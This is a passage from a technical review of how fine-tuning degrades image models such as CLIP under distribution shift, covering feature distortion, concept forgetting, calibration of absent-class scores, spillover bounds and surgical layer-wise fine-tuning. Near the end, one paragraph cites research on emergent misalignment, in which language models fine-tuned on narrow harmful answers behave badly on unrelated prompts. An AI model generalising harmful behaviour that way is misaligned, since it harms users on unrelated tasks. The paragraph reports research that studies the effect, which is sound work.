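GRACE reached 22.4% on attacked images. Its features were also more stable under attack. The cosine between a class's average features on ordinary images and on attacked images was 0.85 for GRACE and 0.57 for WiSE-FT. On natural shifts, the cosines were close, at 0.89 for GRACE and 0.91 for WiSE-FT.

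GRACE scored 10.8 points higher than the zero-shot model on ImageNet and 13.5 points higher on attacked images, but averaged 57.0% on natural shifts, compared with 57.4% for the zero-shot model. That zero-shot average matches neither the 59.5% for ViT-B/16 in the table nor the 49.8% that Yuan and colleagues report for ViT-B/32, so the tests must differ and GRACE can't be ranked with the other methods. Still, GRACE only roughly matched the zero-shot model's accuracy under natural shifts, whereas WiSE-FT, SAE-FT and DiVE all raised it by about 5 points on ViT-B/16.

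## Is distortion the cause? Tests on CLIP and competing explanations

Methods that keep a fine-tuned CLIP model close to its pre-trained version usually lose less accuracy on shifted images. This doesn't show that feature distortion causes the loss, because staying close also preserves the head, the match between image and text embeddings, and the scale of the output scores. The linear theory claims more specifically that fine-tuning changes in-distribution (ID) features more than out-of-distribution (OOD) features, so one head can't fit both. Later studies have tested parts of this claim, and some propose other causes.

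### Which features move

Kumar and colleagues found that ID features usually moved further than OOD features during fine-tuning. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) repeated the measurement on three sizes of CLIP vision transformer. They fine-tuned on ImageNet or on DomainNet photographs and measured how far each image's features moved. On DomainNet, the features of paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches moved further than those of photographs, the opposite of what the distortion theory predicts. On ImageNet, there was no notable difference between ID and OOD features.

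Nam and colleagues suggest that two assumptions of the theory fail here, because the network is not linear and the shifted images do not lie outside the directions that the training images cover. A painting of a dog has much in common with a photograph of one, so training on photographs changes the painting's features too. For these CLIP models, the result rules out the simple account in which OOD features stay fixed. Changed features could still do harm, because a head can stop fitting both kinds of image when their features change in different ways.

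LP-FT provides a second test, since the theory says that a well-fitted starting head limits the damage. For ViT-B/16, the accuracies were:

| Method | DomainNet photographs | Average of four DomainNet shifts | ImageNet | Average of four ImageNet shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 86.0 | 47.5 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 87.7 | 53.0 | 83.1 | 55.6 |
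| Fine-tuning from the probe (LP-FT) | 86.7 | 46.0 | 82.1 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuning from the zero-shot head | 88.5 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |

LP-FT reduced the movement of the features but had the lowest accuracy on both sets of shifts. Linear probing alone, which leaves the features unchanged, scored 10.8 points below the zero-shot model on the DomainNet shifts, a drop three times as large as that from fine-tuning with the zero-shot head as the starting point. Most of LP-FT's drop in accuracy there probably comes from a head that fits photographs too closely.

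Goyal and colleagues found the opposite ranking on ImageNet, with LP-FT more than 5 points ahead of fine-tuning on the distribution shifts. Nam and colleagues used one learning rate for all three starting heads, while Kumar and colleagues had found that LP-FT usually worked best with a smaller one. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, but neither study tested this.

### The link to the text encoder

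Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the connection between CLIP's image and text encoders. They define the energy of an image x and a text t as E(x, t) = −g(x)·h(t), which is low when the two match, and measure how much fine-tuning changes it:

energy gap = mean over x and t of ( E_new(x, t) − E_old(x, t) )²

The texts are 10,000 random sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words) from the text encoder's vocabulary, so most are meaningless. Because the text encoder stays fixed, the gap equals the mean of (u(x)·h(t))², where u(x) = g_new(x) − g_old(x) is the change in the image's embedding. The gap therefore also measures feature movement, except in directions that no text embedding uses, which makes this account closer to feature distortion than it first appears.

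Nam and colleagues compared several methods, including WiSE-FT, that pull a model towards its pre-trained version. Methods with smaller gaps kept a larger share of their ID accuracy on the shifted data. Since all of these methods are designed to keep the model from moving far, other measures of closeness to the pre-trained model might have shown the same pattern.

Their own method, Lipsum-FT, draws M random texts at each training step and adds a penalty to the classification loss:

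(1/2M) · Σₘ ( g_new(x)·h(tₘ) − g_old(x)·h(tₘ) )²

On DomainNet, the method reached 89.0% accuracy on photographs, 6.5 points above the zero-shot model, but its 59.1% on the four shifts was less than a point above the zero-shot model. On ImageNet, it reached 83.3%, and it averaged 62.7% on the four ImageNet shifts, compared with 57.1% for fine-tuning. WiSE-FT reached about 64% on the same ImageNet shifts in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments.

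An earlier method, CAR-FT, applies a similar penalty to a fixed set of texts that describe the context of an image. Switching from fixed to random texts raised accuracy on infographics by 2.5 points, and also changing the form of the penalty added only 0.2 more. The larger gain from random texts supports the idea that fine-tuning disturbs the match between images and text in general, not just their match with texts that name particular classes or contexts.

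### Fitting a new head

*Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* reports that as CLIP was trained further on DomainNet photographs, its accuracy on sketches fell from 65.7% to 58.1% with the original head. Accuracy also fell with refitted heads, so part of the loss came from the features. This is evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that fine-tuned features remain as good as the pre-trained ones and only the head is at fault.

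The linear theory allows for such a fall. In the two-layer example, fine-tuning from a zero head ended with the feature (0.90, 0.80), while the true weights were (0.6, 0.8). The model's root-mean-square error was 0.27 on inputs that vary equally in both directions. The best new head for these inputs, 0.81, lowers the error only to 0.20, because multiplying the feature by a single number can't correct the ratio between its two entries. If the shifted inputs varied only in the second direction, a new head of 1 would remove the error completely. A refitted head therefore shows how useful the features are for the shifted inputs, but it can't show whether distortion in the theory's sense made them worse.

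The same study compared ways of protecting a model during fine-tuning on ImageNet, and found that preserving the model's outputs worked at least as well as preserving its weights. A penalty on changes in the outputs gave 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 62.2% on five distribution shifts, while a penalty on changes in the weights gave 79.9% and 61.6%. LoRA at rank 16 gave 79.2% and 57.3%. Its accuracy on the shifts was higher than that of full fine-tuning (53.8%) but slightly lower than that of the zero-shot model (58.3%).

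### Concept forgetting

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, used new heads to study other tasks, which makes theirs a test under skill shift. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on one dataset and measured the change in linear-probe accuracy on another dataset D:

Δ(D) = probe accuracy on D after fine-tuning − probe accuracy on D before fine-tuning

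They call a negative value "concept forgetting". They did not use zero-shot accuracy because it can fall when image embeddings no longer match the text embeddings, even if the image features still separate the classes.

The ten datasets include road signs, textures, house numbers and satellite images. For five of them, the table gives the average change on the other datasets, in points. L2SP penalises the distance between the new weights and the pre-trained ones, and LDIFS is Mukhoti and colleagues' method. Both start from a linear probe here.

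| Fine-tuned on | Fine-tuning | LP-FT | L2SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | −11.1 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Road signs | −5.9 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Satellite landscapes | −5.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| Car models | −1.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Fine-tuning made the features less useful for other tasks in every case. The drop in usefulness was smallest after training on ImageNet, the most varied of these five datasets. Probing before fine-tuning reduced the drop, as expected from the distortion theory, but did not remove it. The drop was also smaller for larger models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the average change on five other datasets was −4.0 points for a CLIP ResNet-50 and −2.3 for the much larger ViT-L/14.

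LDIFS penalises movement in feature space:

L_LDIFS = L_CE + λ · mean ‖Φ_new(x) − Φ_old(x)‖²

where L_CE is the usual classification loss and Φ(x) joins the features from several layers into one list. Preserving only the last layer's features was not effective. The penalty uses only the fine-tuning images, yet it also kept the features of images from other datasets close to their old values. It cost little accuracy on the new task, with 97.0% on house numbers compared with 97.3% for standard fine-tuning. L2SP cost more on road signs, where it reached 95.0% and fine-tuning 98.5%.

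LDIFS let the weights move further than L2SP did but kept the features closer to the original model's, and it forgot less in four of the five rows above. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how much the features change, and the distance between the weights is only a rough proxy for that. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) goes further by preserving which images lie near each other in feature space, and it reduced concept forgetting more than the other fine-tuning methods it was compared with.

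### Zero-shot accuracy at matched learning rates

Zero-shot accuracy can fall much further than probe accuracy. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at the same learning rates. Xia trained 80 models starting from CLIP ViT-B/32, one for each combination of two methods, two datasets (satellite landscapes and pet breeds), four learning rates and five random seeds. Xia then tested their zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects in 100 classes, where the pre-trained model scored 60.2%.

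| Fine-tuned on | Method | Accuracy on the new task | Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite landscapes | Full fine-tuning | 99.0 | 11.3 |
| Satellite landscapes | LoRA | 96.6 | 45.1 |
| Pet breeds | Full fine-tuning | 88.9 | 8.5 |
| Pet breeds | LoRA | 70.8 | 58.0 |

These are averages over the four learning rates, which makes the last row misleading. At the lowest rate, LoRA barely learned the pet breeds (19.1%), so it had little chance to forget anything. At the highest rate, it reached 91.9% on pets and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100. The best setting for full fine-tuning reached 91.2% on pets but kept only 5.0% on CIFAR-100.

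Xia also measured attention drift, the change in how widely the network spreads its attention over the patches of an image. Across runs, models whose attention stayed broad kept more zero-shot accuracy, with a correlation of 0.61 for satellite images and 0.90 for pets. Each correlation is computed over both methods and all learning rates together, so anything that differs between gentle and aggressive training could produce it. Xia uses attention drift to describe how much the model has changed and does not claim that it causes the loss of accuracy.

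Separate studies by Xia and colleagues and by Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models of the same size on the same satellite dataset. Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 49 points in one study, while probe accuracy on other datasets fell by 5.7 points on average in the other. The training settings and test tasks differ, but the gap suggests that most of the zero-shot loss occurs because image and text embeddings no longer match, as Nam and colleagues propose, and that the image features keep most of their information.

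*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers trained on one task after another. A linear map from the new features back to the old ones restored most of the lost accuracy on the first task. The remaining gap suggests that some information was actually lost.

### Scores for absent classes

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, argue that fine-tuning often improves the features and that the loss of accuracy comes from the output scores. In one experiment, they took a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned it on sketches, or on paintings and cartoons, from a random half of the classes. They then tested it on images of the same style from all the classes. This is a domain shift because each image's correct label doesn't change, but the fine-tuning data leave out half of the labels.

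Accuracy on the absent classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. To find out why, Mai and colleagues first tested the features without the head. They averaged the features of held-out images in each class, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. With this method, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%.

They then split the predicted probability of an absent class c into two factors. Let z be the exponential of a class's score, S the classes in the fine-tuning data, and U the absent classes:

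P(c|x) = [ Σ_U z / (Σ_S z + Σ_U z) ] × [ z_c / Σ_U z ]

The first factor is the probability that the image belongs to any absent class, and the second is the probability of a particular absent class given that it belongs to one of them. Fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy when the model had to choose only among absent classes, so the problem is in the first factor. During fine-tuning the right answer is never an absent class, so training pushes down the scores of all the absent classes. Their weights in the head move in nearly the same direction, which preserves the differences between them.

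The repair is to add a constant γ to the score of every absent class. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a sketch of a lemon scores 4 for "lemon" and 2 for "banana", both absent from the fine-tuning data, and 6 for "dog", which was present. The model answers "dog". With γ = 3 the scores become 7, 5 and 6, and the answer is "lemon". The accuracies, averaged over the two sets of images, were:

| Model | Classes in the fine-tuning data | Absent classes |
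|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned, γ from average score gaps | 80.3 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuned, γ from simulated absent classes | 60.1 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuned, γ chosen on the test data | 73.6 | 47.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 |

Choosing γ is hard in practice, because the two estimates that don't use data from the absent classes give very different trade-offs. Calibration recovers more accuracy than the model had lost, but even with γ chosen on the test data, accuracy on the absent classes is 22 points below that of a model fine-tuned on all of them.

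Freezing the head is a worse remedy. In the nearest-average test on the same images, accuracy on the absent classes was 36.3% with a frozen head and 50.5% when the head could change. Mai and colleagues suggest that a frozen head can't lower the absent classes' scores, so training lowers them by changing the features.

Their explanation for the better features uses the same arithmetic as the two-layer linear model. Kumar and colleagues are concerned with inputs perpendicular to the training data, whose features do not change during fine-tuning. But a sketch of a class missing from the training data has much in common with the sketches in it, so fine-tuning adapts its features to sketches too.

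### Do the two results conflict?

Mukhoti and colleagues found that fine-tuning worsened features for untrained tasks, while Mai and colleagues found that it improved features for untrained classes. Both evaluated the features without the fine-tuned head, so the head's scores alone can't explain the difference. The choice of test images is a better explanation. Mai and colleagues tested other classes in the same new style, and explicitly did not require the model to stay accurate on the original kind of image. Mukhoti and colleagues tested unrelated datasets, such as cars after training on house numbers.

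The gains that Mai and colleagues found on absent classes shrink, and can become losses, as the training data become narrower. On sketches, fine-tuning on 118 random classes improved accuracy on absent classes by 15.6 points, but fine-tuning on the 118 dog classes improved it by only 5.5. On Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of household and office objects in four styles, fine-tuning lowered it by 2.6 points with five random classes and by 7.4 with five similar classes.

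The choice of optimiser also matters. Mai and colleagues used a single score to summarise the trade-off between accuracy on trained and absent classes over all values of γ. On Office-Home, the pre-trained model scored about 0.5. Fine-tuning with SGD gave scores between 0.57 and 0.63 at every learning rate tested, but with several adaptive optimisers, the family that includes AdamW, the score fell below 0.05 at high learning rates. Because the score covers every value of γ, calibration cannot repair the damage behind a drop this large.

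Calibration also helps little when the fine-tuning data contain every class, as in the ImageNet experiments with CLIP, because there are no absent classes to correct. The drop in accuracy on paintings or sketches must then have another cause.

### Changes that fine-tuning forces elsewhere

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ask more generally how much fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's predictions on other inputs. They call this change spillover and prove a lower bound on it.

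Let J(x) be the list of derivatives of the model's output for x with respect to each parameter. A small change Δ in the parameters then changes the output by about J(x)·Δ. Gradient descent on m examples builds Δ almost entirely from J(x₁), …, J(xₘ), and the directions that these lists span form the fine-tuning tangent space. The tangent-space overlap γ_ov measures how strongly steps in this space affect the evaluation inputs:

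γ_ov² = smallest value, over all directions v of length one in the tangent space, of the mean of (J(x)·v)²

The mean runs over the evaluation inputs. If γ_ov is above zero, every direction that fine-tuning can use changes some evaluation outputs.

For a model that is linear in its parameters, the bound takes two steps. Let r be the list of errors on the fine-tuning examples before training. To remove them, Δ must have length at least ‖r‖/σ, where σ is the largest factor by which the matrix with rows J(xᵢ) can stretch a vector. Each unit of length changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ_ov in root mean square. Therefore

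mean of (f_new(x) − f_old(x))² ≥ (γ_ov · ‖r‖ / σ)²

Awasthi and colleagues extend this to nonlinear models, up to a constant factor. The result assumes squared loss, small enough starting errors, and derivatives that change little near the starting weights. The number of examples must also be small, because γ_ov is a minimum over all directions in the tangent space and tends to shrink as examples add directions.

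Limiting how far the parameters move does not prevent spillover. To raise the output of a linear model f(x) = θ·x on (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent changes θ by (1, 0), which also raises the output on (0.5, 0) by 0.5. If all the inputs are ten times larger, the same correction on (10, 0) needs a change of only (0.1, 0), a tenth as large, but the output on (5, 0) still rises by 0.5. Gradient descent in a linear model already finds the smallest change that fits the examples, so a penalty on movement reduces spillover only by fitting them less well.

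Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression and on small neural networks, including one with a single attention layer. They pre-trained each model on two populations of synthetic inputs, A and B, changed the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those examples, and measured the spillover, or change on B. Spillover grew with the number of directions the two populations shared. In the attention model, a penalty on parameter movement greatly reduced how far the parameters moved, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large.

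They also increased the variance of B up to 80-fold, which put it further from A on average, and spillover grew. They conclude that distance between inputs does not predict spillover. This test is less convincing than the others, because larger inputs to a linear model produce larger changes in its output regardless of their direction.

Evidence from language models suggests that some kinds of distance do matter. *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers to behave badly on unrelated questions. In all twelve settings it tested, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that prompts were less affected the further their internal representations were from those of the training data, measured before fine-tuning. Distance between internal representations may track shared gradient directions better than distance between raw inputs.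 *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate-to-high overlap between activation changes on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. Both results are compatible with the spillover account, but neither paper measured tangent-space overlap.

### Spillover and the 2022 theorem

Spillover measures changes in predictions, whether or not accuracy falls. A classifier that improves on African satellite images after training on North American ones also has spillover. Kumar and colleagues' theorem is about error, and the harm it describes comes from features that stay the same while the head changes.

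The two-layer example shows how both can describe the same training run. The feature starts at (0.6, 0.8), the head at 0, and the only training input is (1, 0) with label 0.6. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both outputs depend on the head. The initial derivatives with respect to (v, b₁, b₂) are (0.6, 0, 0) for the first input and (0.8, 0, 0) for the second, so the tangent-space overlap is 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore changes the prediction on (0, 1), from 0 to 0.53. This spillover helps, because the correct output is 0.80. The distortion theorem concerns the remaining error of 0.27.

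The linear approximation behind the spillover bound misses that error. At the start only the head has a nonzero derivative, so the approximation moves only the head, from 0 to 1, and predicts exactly 0.80. Real training also changes b₁, which causes the distortion. If the head starts at the probe's solution, the training error is zero, so nothing changes in either the approximation or real training.

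### What each account predicts

The explanations differ most in what they imply about shifted inputs and about which fix should work. The table also includes simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on easy cues, which Trivedi and colleagues consider alongside distortion.

| Account | What fine-tuning does | What should restore accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distortion | Changes the features of ID inputs more than those of OOD inputs, so one head can't fit both | A well-fitted starting head; a new head on OOD data helps at least partly |
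| Lost link to text | Moves image embeddings relative to text embeddings | Preserving image-text scores during training; a new head fitted to images |
| Concept forgetting | Removes information about other tasks from the features | Preserving features during training; a new head is not enough |
| Biased scores | Lowers the scores of absent classes and often improves the features | Adding a constant to those scores |
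| Spillover | Changes outputs wherever gradients overlap with those of the training data, for better or worse | Keeping updates out of the shared directions; small steps are not enough |
| Simplicity bias | Makes the model rely on a cue that happens to predict the training labels | Training examples in which the cue is misleading |

Some existing results favour one explanation over another. On DomainNet sketches, Trivedi and colleagues' fine-tuned model fitted the training images well but did much worse than the probe on new sketches. In the linear model, distortion doesn't lower ID accuracy, so they suspect that the fine-tuned model had learned shortcuts. The 49-point fall in zero-shot accuracy after training on satellite images suggests that the model lost the link between its features and text, rather than the features themselves. The 3.5% accuracy on absent classes comes mostly from biased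 scores.

The engineers could run a similar diagnosis on the satellite classifier with a few labelled African images. They would use the images to fit one new head on the fine-tuned features and another on the pre-trained features. If the fine-tuned features did as well or better, the problem would be the original head, and refitting it would be enough. If they did worse, fine-tuning would have removed something useful for Africa, and the engineers would have to train again with a method that preserves the features. If adding a constant to the scores of a few categories closed most of the gap, the likely cause would be that those categories were rare or missing in the North American data.

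## Image models under changed inputs and changed labels

The engineers could use a few labelled African images to train the satellite classifier as well as diagnose it. In the earlier image experiments, models had no training examples from the distribution they were tested on, but here the model has to adapt to a new distribution using a small labelled sample from it. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, using nine datasets grouped by kind of shift.

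"Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts" compares two ways to fine-tune a network on a small target dataset after training it on a large source dataset. One trains all the weights. The other, surgical fine-tuning, trains one block of neighbouring layers and freezes the rest. The experiments measured accuracy on other target images and repeated surgical fine-tuning for every block to find which one was best to train.

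### Which block to tune

Seven of the datasets represent three kinds of shift:

- Input-level shifts change the look of the images. CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C contain images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with added noise, blur, snow and similar corruptions. The target samples had 1,000 and 5,000 images.
- Feature-level shifts change the subclasses within each category. Living-17 and Entity-30 return here, with 50 labelled target images per category.
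- Output-level shifts change how the label relates to what the image shows. In CIFAR-Flip the images stay the same, but label y becomes 9 − y, so every airplane (0) is now a truck (9). In Waterbirds the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background in the source data. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender in the source data. The target data for these last two contain every combination equally often, with 400 labelled images.

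For each dataset, Lee and colleagues chose the best block on held-out target images. The accuracies on the target data were:

| Dataset | Kind of shift | Best part to tune | Before adaptation | Full fine-tuning | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Input | First block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | Input | First block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | Feature | Middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
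| Entity-30 | Feature | Middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output | Last layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | Output | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Output | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Tuning one block was better than full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, by 2.8 points on average. The gain is smaller than the standard error over three runs on Living-17, and not much larger than it on Waterbirds. (Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes, so the scores of about 30% before adaptation are probably accuracies on the worst combination of label and background or gender, although Lee and colleagues call them average accuracies.) The size of the gain also depends on the model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a CLIP vision transformer, tuning a middle block reached 86.1% and full fine-tuning reached 77.3%.

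### Where the two classifications disagree

Input-level shifts are domain shifts, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. CIFAR-Flip is a pure skill shift, because the images stay the same and every label changes. If all the datasets were like these, the advice would be to tune the early layers after a domain shift and the last layer after a skill shift.

Waterbirds and CelebA don't fit this rule. In Waterbirds, the correct label depends on the bird in both the source and the target data, so P(y|x) is the same and this is a domain shift. The last layer is still the best one to tune, probably because it learned to rely on the background in the source data. If the two kinds of bird were equally common in the source data, a water background would mean a waterbird 95% of the time, compared with 50% in the balanced target data, so the relationship between background and label has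 changed. If the network already has features for the bird itself, refitting the last layer is enough to give them more weight.

Feature-level shifts are harder to classify. Living-17 counted as a domain shift in the ten-shift experiment, but its source data contain no polar bears, so they can't be used to tell whether the rule for polar bears has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proposes a measure of concept shift that stays well defined in such cases.

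Their measure uses optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the total distance between partners is small. It then compares the labels within each pair:

concept shift = mean over pairs (x_S, x_T) of the distance between P_S(y|x_S) and P_T(y|x_T)

This method would find zero concept shift if it paired polar bears with black bears, because the labels agree, and positive concept shift if it paired them with white dogs, because the labels differ. The result therefore depends on how we measure the distance between images, and using pixels could give a different result from using a network's features. A network trained on black bears may have useful detectors for fur and ears and a suitable head for "bear", but lack the intermediate step that connects a white bear to that head. This would explain why a middle block worked best, though the experiment did not test this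 explanation.

Lee and colleagues offer a more general intuition, in which an image and its label result from several independent steps, such as choosing an object, drawing it and photographing it. A shift often changes only one step, so only the matching part of the network should need to change.

### Why the right layer depends on the shift

Two short proofs make this intuition precise for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = v·ReLU(Bx), that is perfect on the source data. In the first, every input x becomes Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the labels stay the same. Some kinds of blur and changes in brightness have this form. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly. Changing only the head v may not work. For example, if all the entries of Bx are positive for every image and A reverses the sign of every input, the ReLU units output zero for every image, so no choice of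 v can distinguish them.

Suppose the inputs stay the same and every label y becomes t·y. Multiplying the head by t solves the new task. Changing only B can fail. For example, if t = −1 and the head weights are positive, the task requires negative outputs, but no choice of B can produce them.

These proofs cover what each layer could express, but full fine-tuning could express both solutions, so the proofs don't explain why it did worse. Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues addresses this for the two-layer linear model. The rule is the same in the source and target data, which makes this a pure domain shift. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and the other half vary in directions perpendicular to all the source inputs. The network starts with zero error on the source data and a single feature (k = 1).

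If only the first layer changes, the target error falls to zero:

1. In the new directions, the sample is large enough to cover every direction, and fitting it gives the right weights.
2. In the source directions that the sample covers, fitting it also gives the right weights.
3. In the source directions that the sample misses, the features keep their old values. The head has not changed, so the old predictions stay correct.

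Full fine-tuning keeps v² − ‖b‖² constant, where v is the head weight and b is the row of feature weights. To fit the new directions, b almost always has to change length, so v has to change too. The changed head then gives wrong predictions on inputs whose features kept their old values.

The earlier two-dimensional example needs only one more input dimension to show this. Let the true weights be (0.6, 0.8, 1) and the source inputs vary only in the first two dimensions. After pre-training, the feature is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the head is 1. The target sample contains (1, 0, 0) with label 0.6 and (0, 0, 1) with label 1. The results are:

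| What changes | Final feature | Final head | Prediction on (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | (0.60, 0.80, 1.00) | 1.00 | 0.80 (correct) |
| Both layers | (0.49, 0.80, 0.81) | 1.24 | 0.99 |

Full fine-tuning makes a previously correct prediction worse. Linear probing first would not help, because the head already has the best value for this sample on the old features, which is 1. Kumar and colleagues' proof for LP-FT does not cover this case because the features are imperfect.

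The damage comes from having too little target data. If the sample also contained (0, 1, 0) with label 0.8, both methods would end with the correct weights. The theorem requires more than 10·d_new·log(2/δ) examples, where d_new is the number of new directions and δ the allowed probability of failure, but fewer than the number of source directions. With 10 new directions, 1,000 source directions and δ = 0.05, that means between about 370 and 1,000 examples. The theorem proves only that the error of full fine-tuning is above zero, not how large it is. On CIFAR-C, the advantage of tuning the first block appeared with a single image per class and shrank as the sample grew, which fits this account.

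### Satellite images from Africa

The two remaining datasets have shifts that occurred naturally. One is the running example, with 62 labelled African images for adaptation (one per category) and the rest of about 2,500 African images for testing. The other asks whether a tissue image from a new hospital shows a tumour, with 100 labelled images. Lee and colleagues expected the hospital shift to resemble an input-level shift, because lighting differs between hospitals, and the satellite shift to resemble a feature-level one, because the shape and spacing of buildings differ. They used CLIP models that they had already fine-tuned on the source data:

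| Weights trained on the new sample | Tissue, SGD | Tissue, AdamW | Africa, SGD | Africa, AdamW | Africa, larger model, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
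| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |

With the SGD optimiser, the results match the expectation. Tuning the embedding layer, which comes first, worked best for tissue, and tuning the last three blocks worked best for Africa. With AdamW, the differences on tissue nearly vanish. Training all the weights of the smaller model with AdamW on the 62 African images left accuracy 12.5 points lower than no fine-tuning. With the larger model, training all the weights was slightly ahead, but by less than the spread between runs. An engineer with 62 images and a medium-sized model should tune the last few blocks, but the case for tuning only some layers weakens with a better starting model.

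Full fine-tuning can do more harm when there are no labels. Lee and colleagues tried an adaptation method that takes one unlabelled test image, makes altered copies, and updates the weights so that the averaged prediction for the copies becomes more confident. When they reset the weights after every image, updating all the layers worked best, with 47.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C compared with 46.5% without adaptation. When they kept the updates from one image to the next, accuracy fell to 1.8% if they updated all the layers but rose to 49.0% if they updated only the first block. They attribute the fall to many small updates gradually distorting the pre-trained features.

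### When more examples of the old rule hurt

In Theorem 1 the source data are always correct and the only danger is forgetting them, but after a skill shift the source data are partly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues use ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights) to work out how the damage depends on the amount of such data. The true weights change from β in training to β′ at test time. The paper describes this change by the ratio of their lengths, κ = ‖β′‖/‖β‖, and the angle θ between them.

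If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the earlier condition for unlimited data to be better than none becomes κ·cos θ > ½. Nguyen and colleagues' new result covers the amounts in between. They let the number of examples and the number of inputs grow together at a fixed ratio, and set λ to the best value for the old rule. As the amount of data increases, the error then moves steadily from its value with no data to its value with unlimited data. If κ·cos θ is below ½, any amount of training data makes the model worse than predicting zero, and more data makes it worse still. If it equals ½, the amount of data makes no difference.

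They call this boundary a phase transition because the lowest error achievable with any amount of data has a kink there, much as a material's properties change abruptly at its melting point. Unlimited data gives the lowest error on one side of the boundary, and no data gives the lowest error on the other. Label noise changes how fast the error moves between its no-data and unlimited-data values, but not where the boundary lies.

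Suppose 30% of the signal comes from features that still predict the output at test time, and the rest comes from features that no longer do. Then κ·cos θ = 0.3, and the error, in units of ‖β‖², rises from 0.3 with no data to 0.7 with unlimited data. If that share is 70%, the error falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

The pattern is more complicated when some features vary much more than others, because a model learns the effects of high-variance features first. If the rule changes strongly for the low-variance features, more data helps at first, then hurts once the model starts to learn the outdated part of the rule. If the rule changes for the high-variance features, more data hurts at first and helps later.

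Nguyen and colleagues found the same behaviour in small transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Longer prompts helped when the rule for the final question was close to the rule in the examples, and hurt when it was not. They also trained digit classifiers on up to 60,000 images and, at test time, shuffled the lower-variance features between images. When few features were left intact, classifiers trained on more images did worse than those trained on fewer. The shuffling produces combinations of features that real images never have, so this test changes the inputs as well as the rule.

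Their model has only one layer, so it cannot keep old features while learning a new head. This limitation matters on CIFAR-Flip. The source-trained network gets every flipped label wrong, as expected when the rule changes completely, but it reaches 93.8% accuracy with 1,000 new labels and a new last layer. The old examples gave the network useful features even though they harmed the head. But CIFAR-Flip is an easy skill shift because the new labels divide the images into the same ten groups. When a new rule groups the inputs differently, as with field boundaries and cropland, the old features may not be enough, and then retraining only the last layer can't solve the task.

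### Fine-tuning depth as a diagnosis

If each kind of shift has its own best layer to tune, an engineer could infer the shift from the layers that need to change. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 classifier and then tuning each part in turn. When they damaged the first block, tuning that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 68.8% for tuning the second block and 33.7% for the last layer. Damage to the last layer was harder to identify, because tuning the third block repaired it just as well as tuning the last layer did. Knowing which part was damaged helped little except when it was the first block, because full fine-tuning came within a point of the best result in the other three cases.

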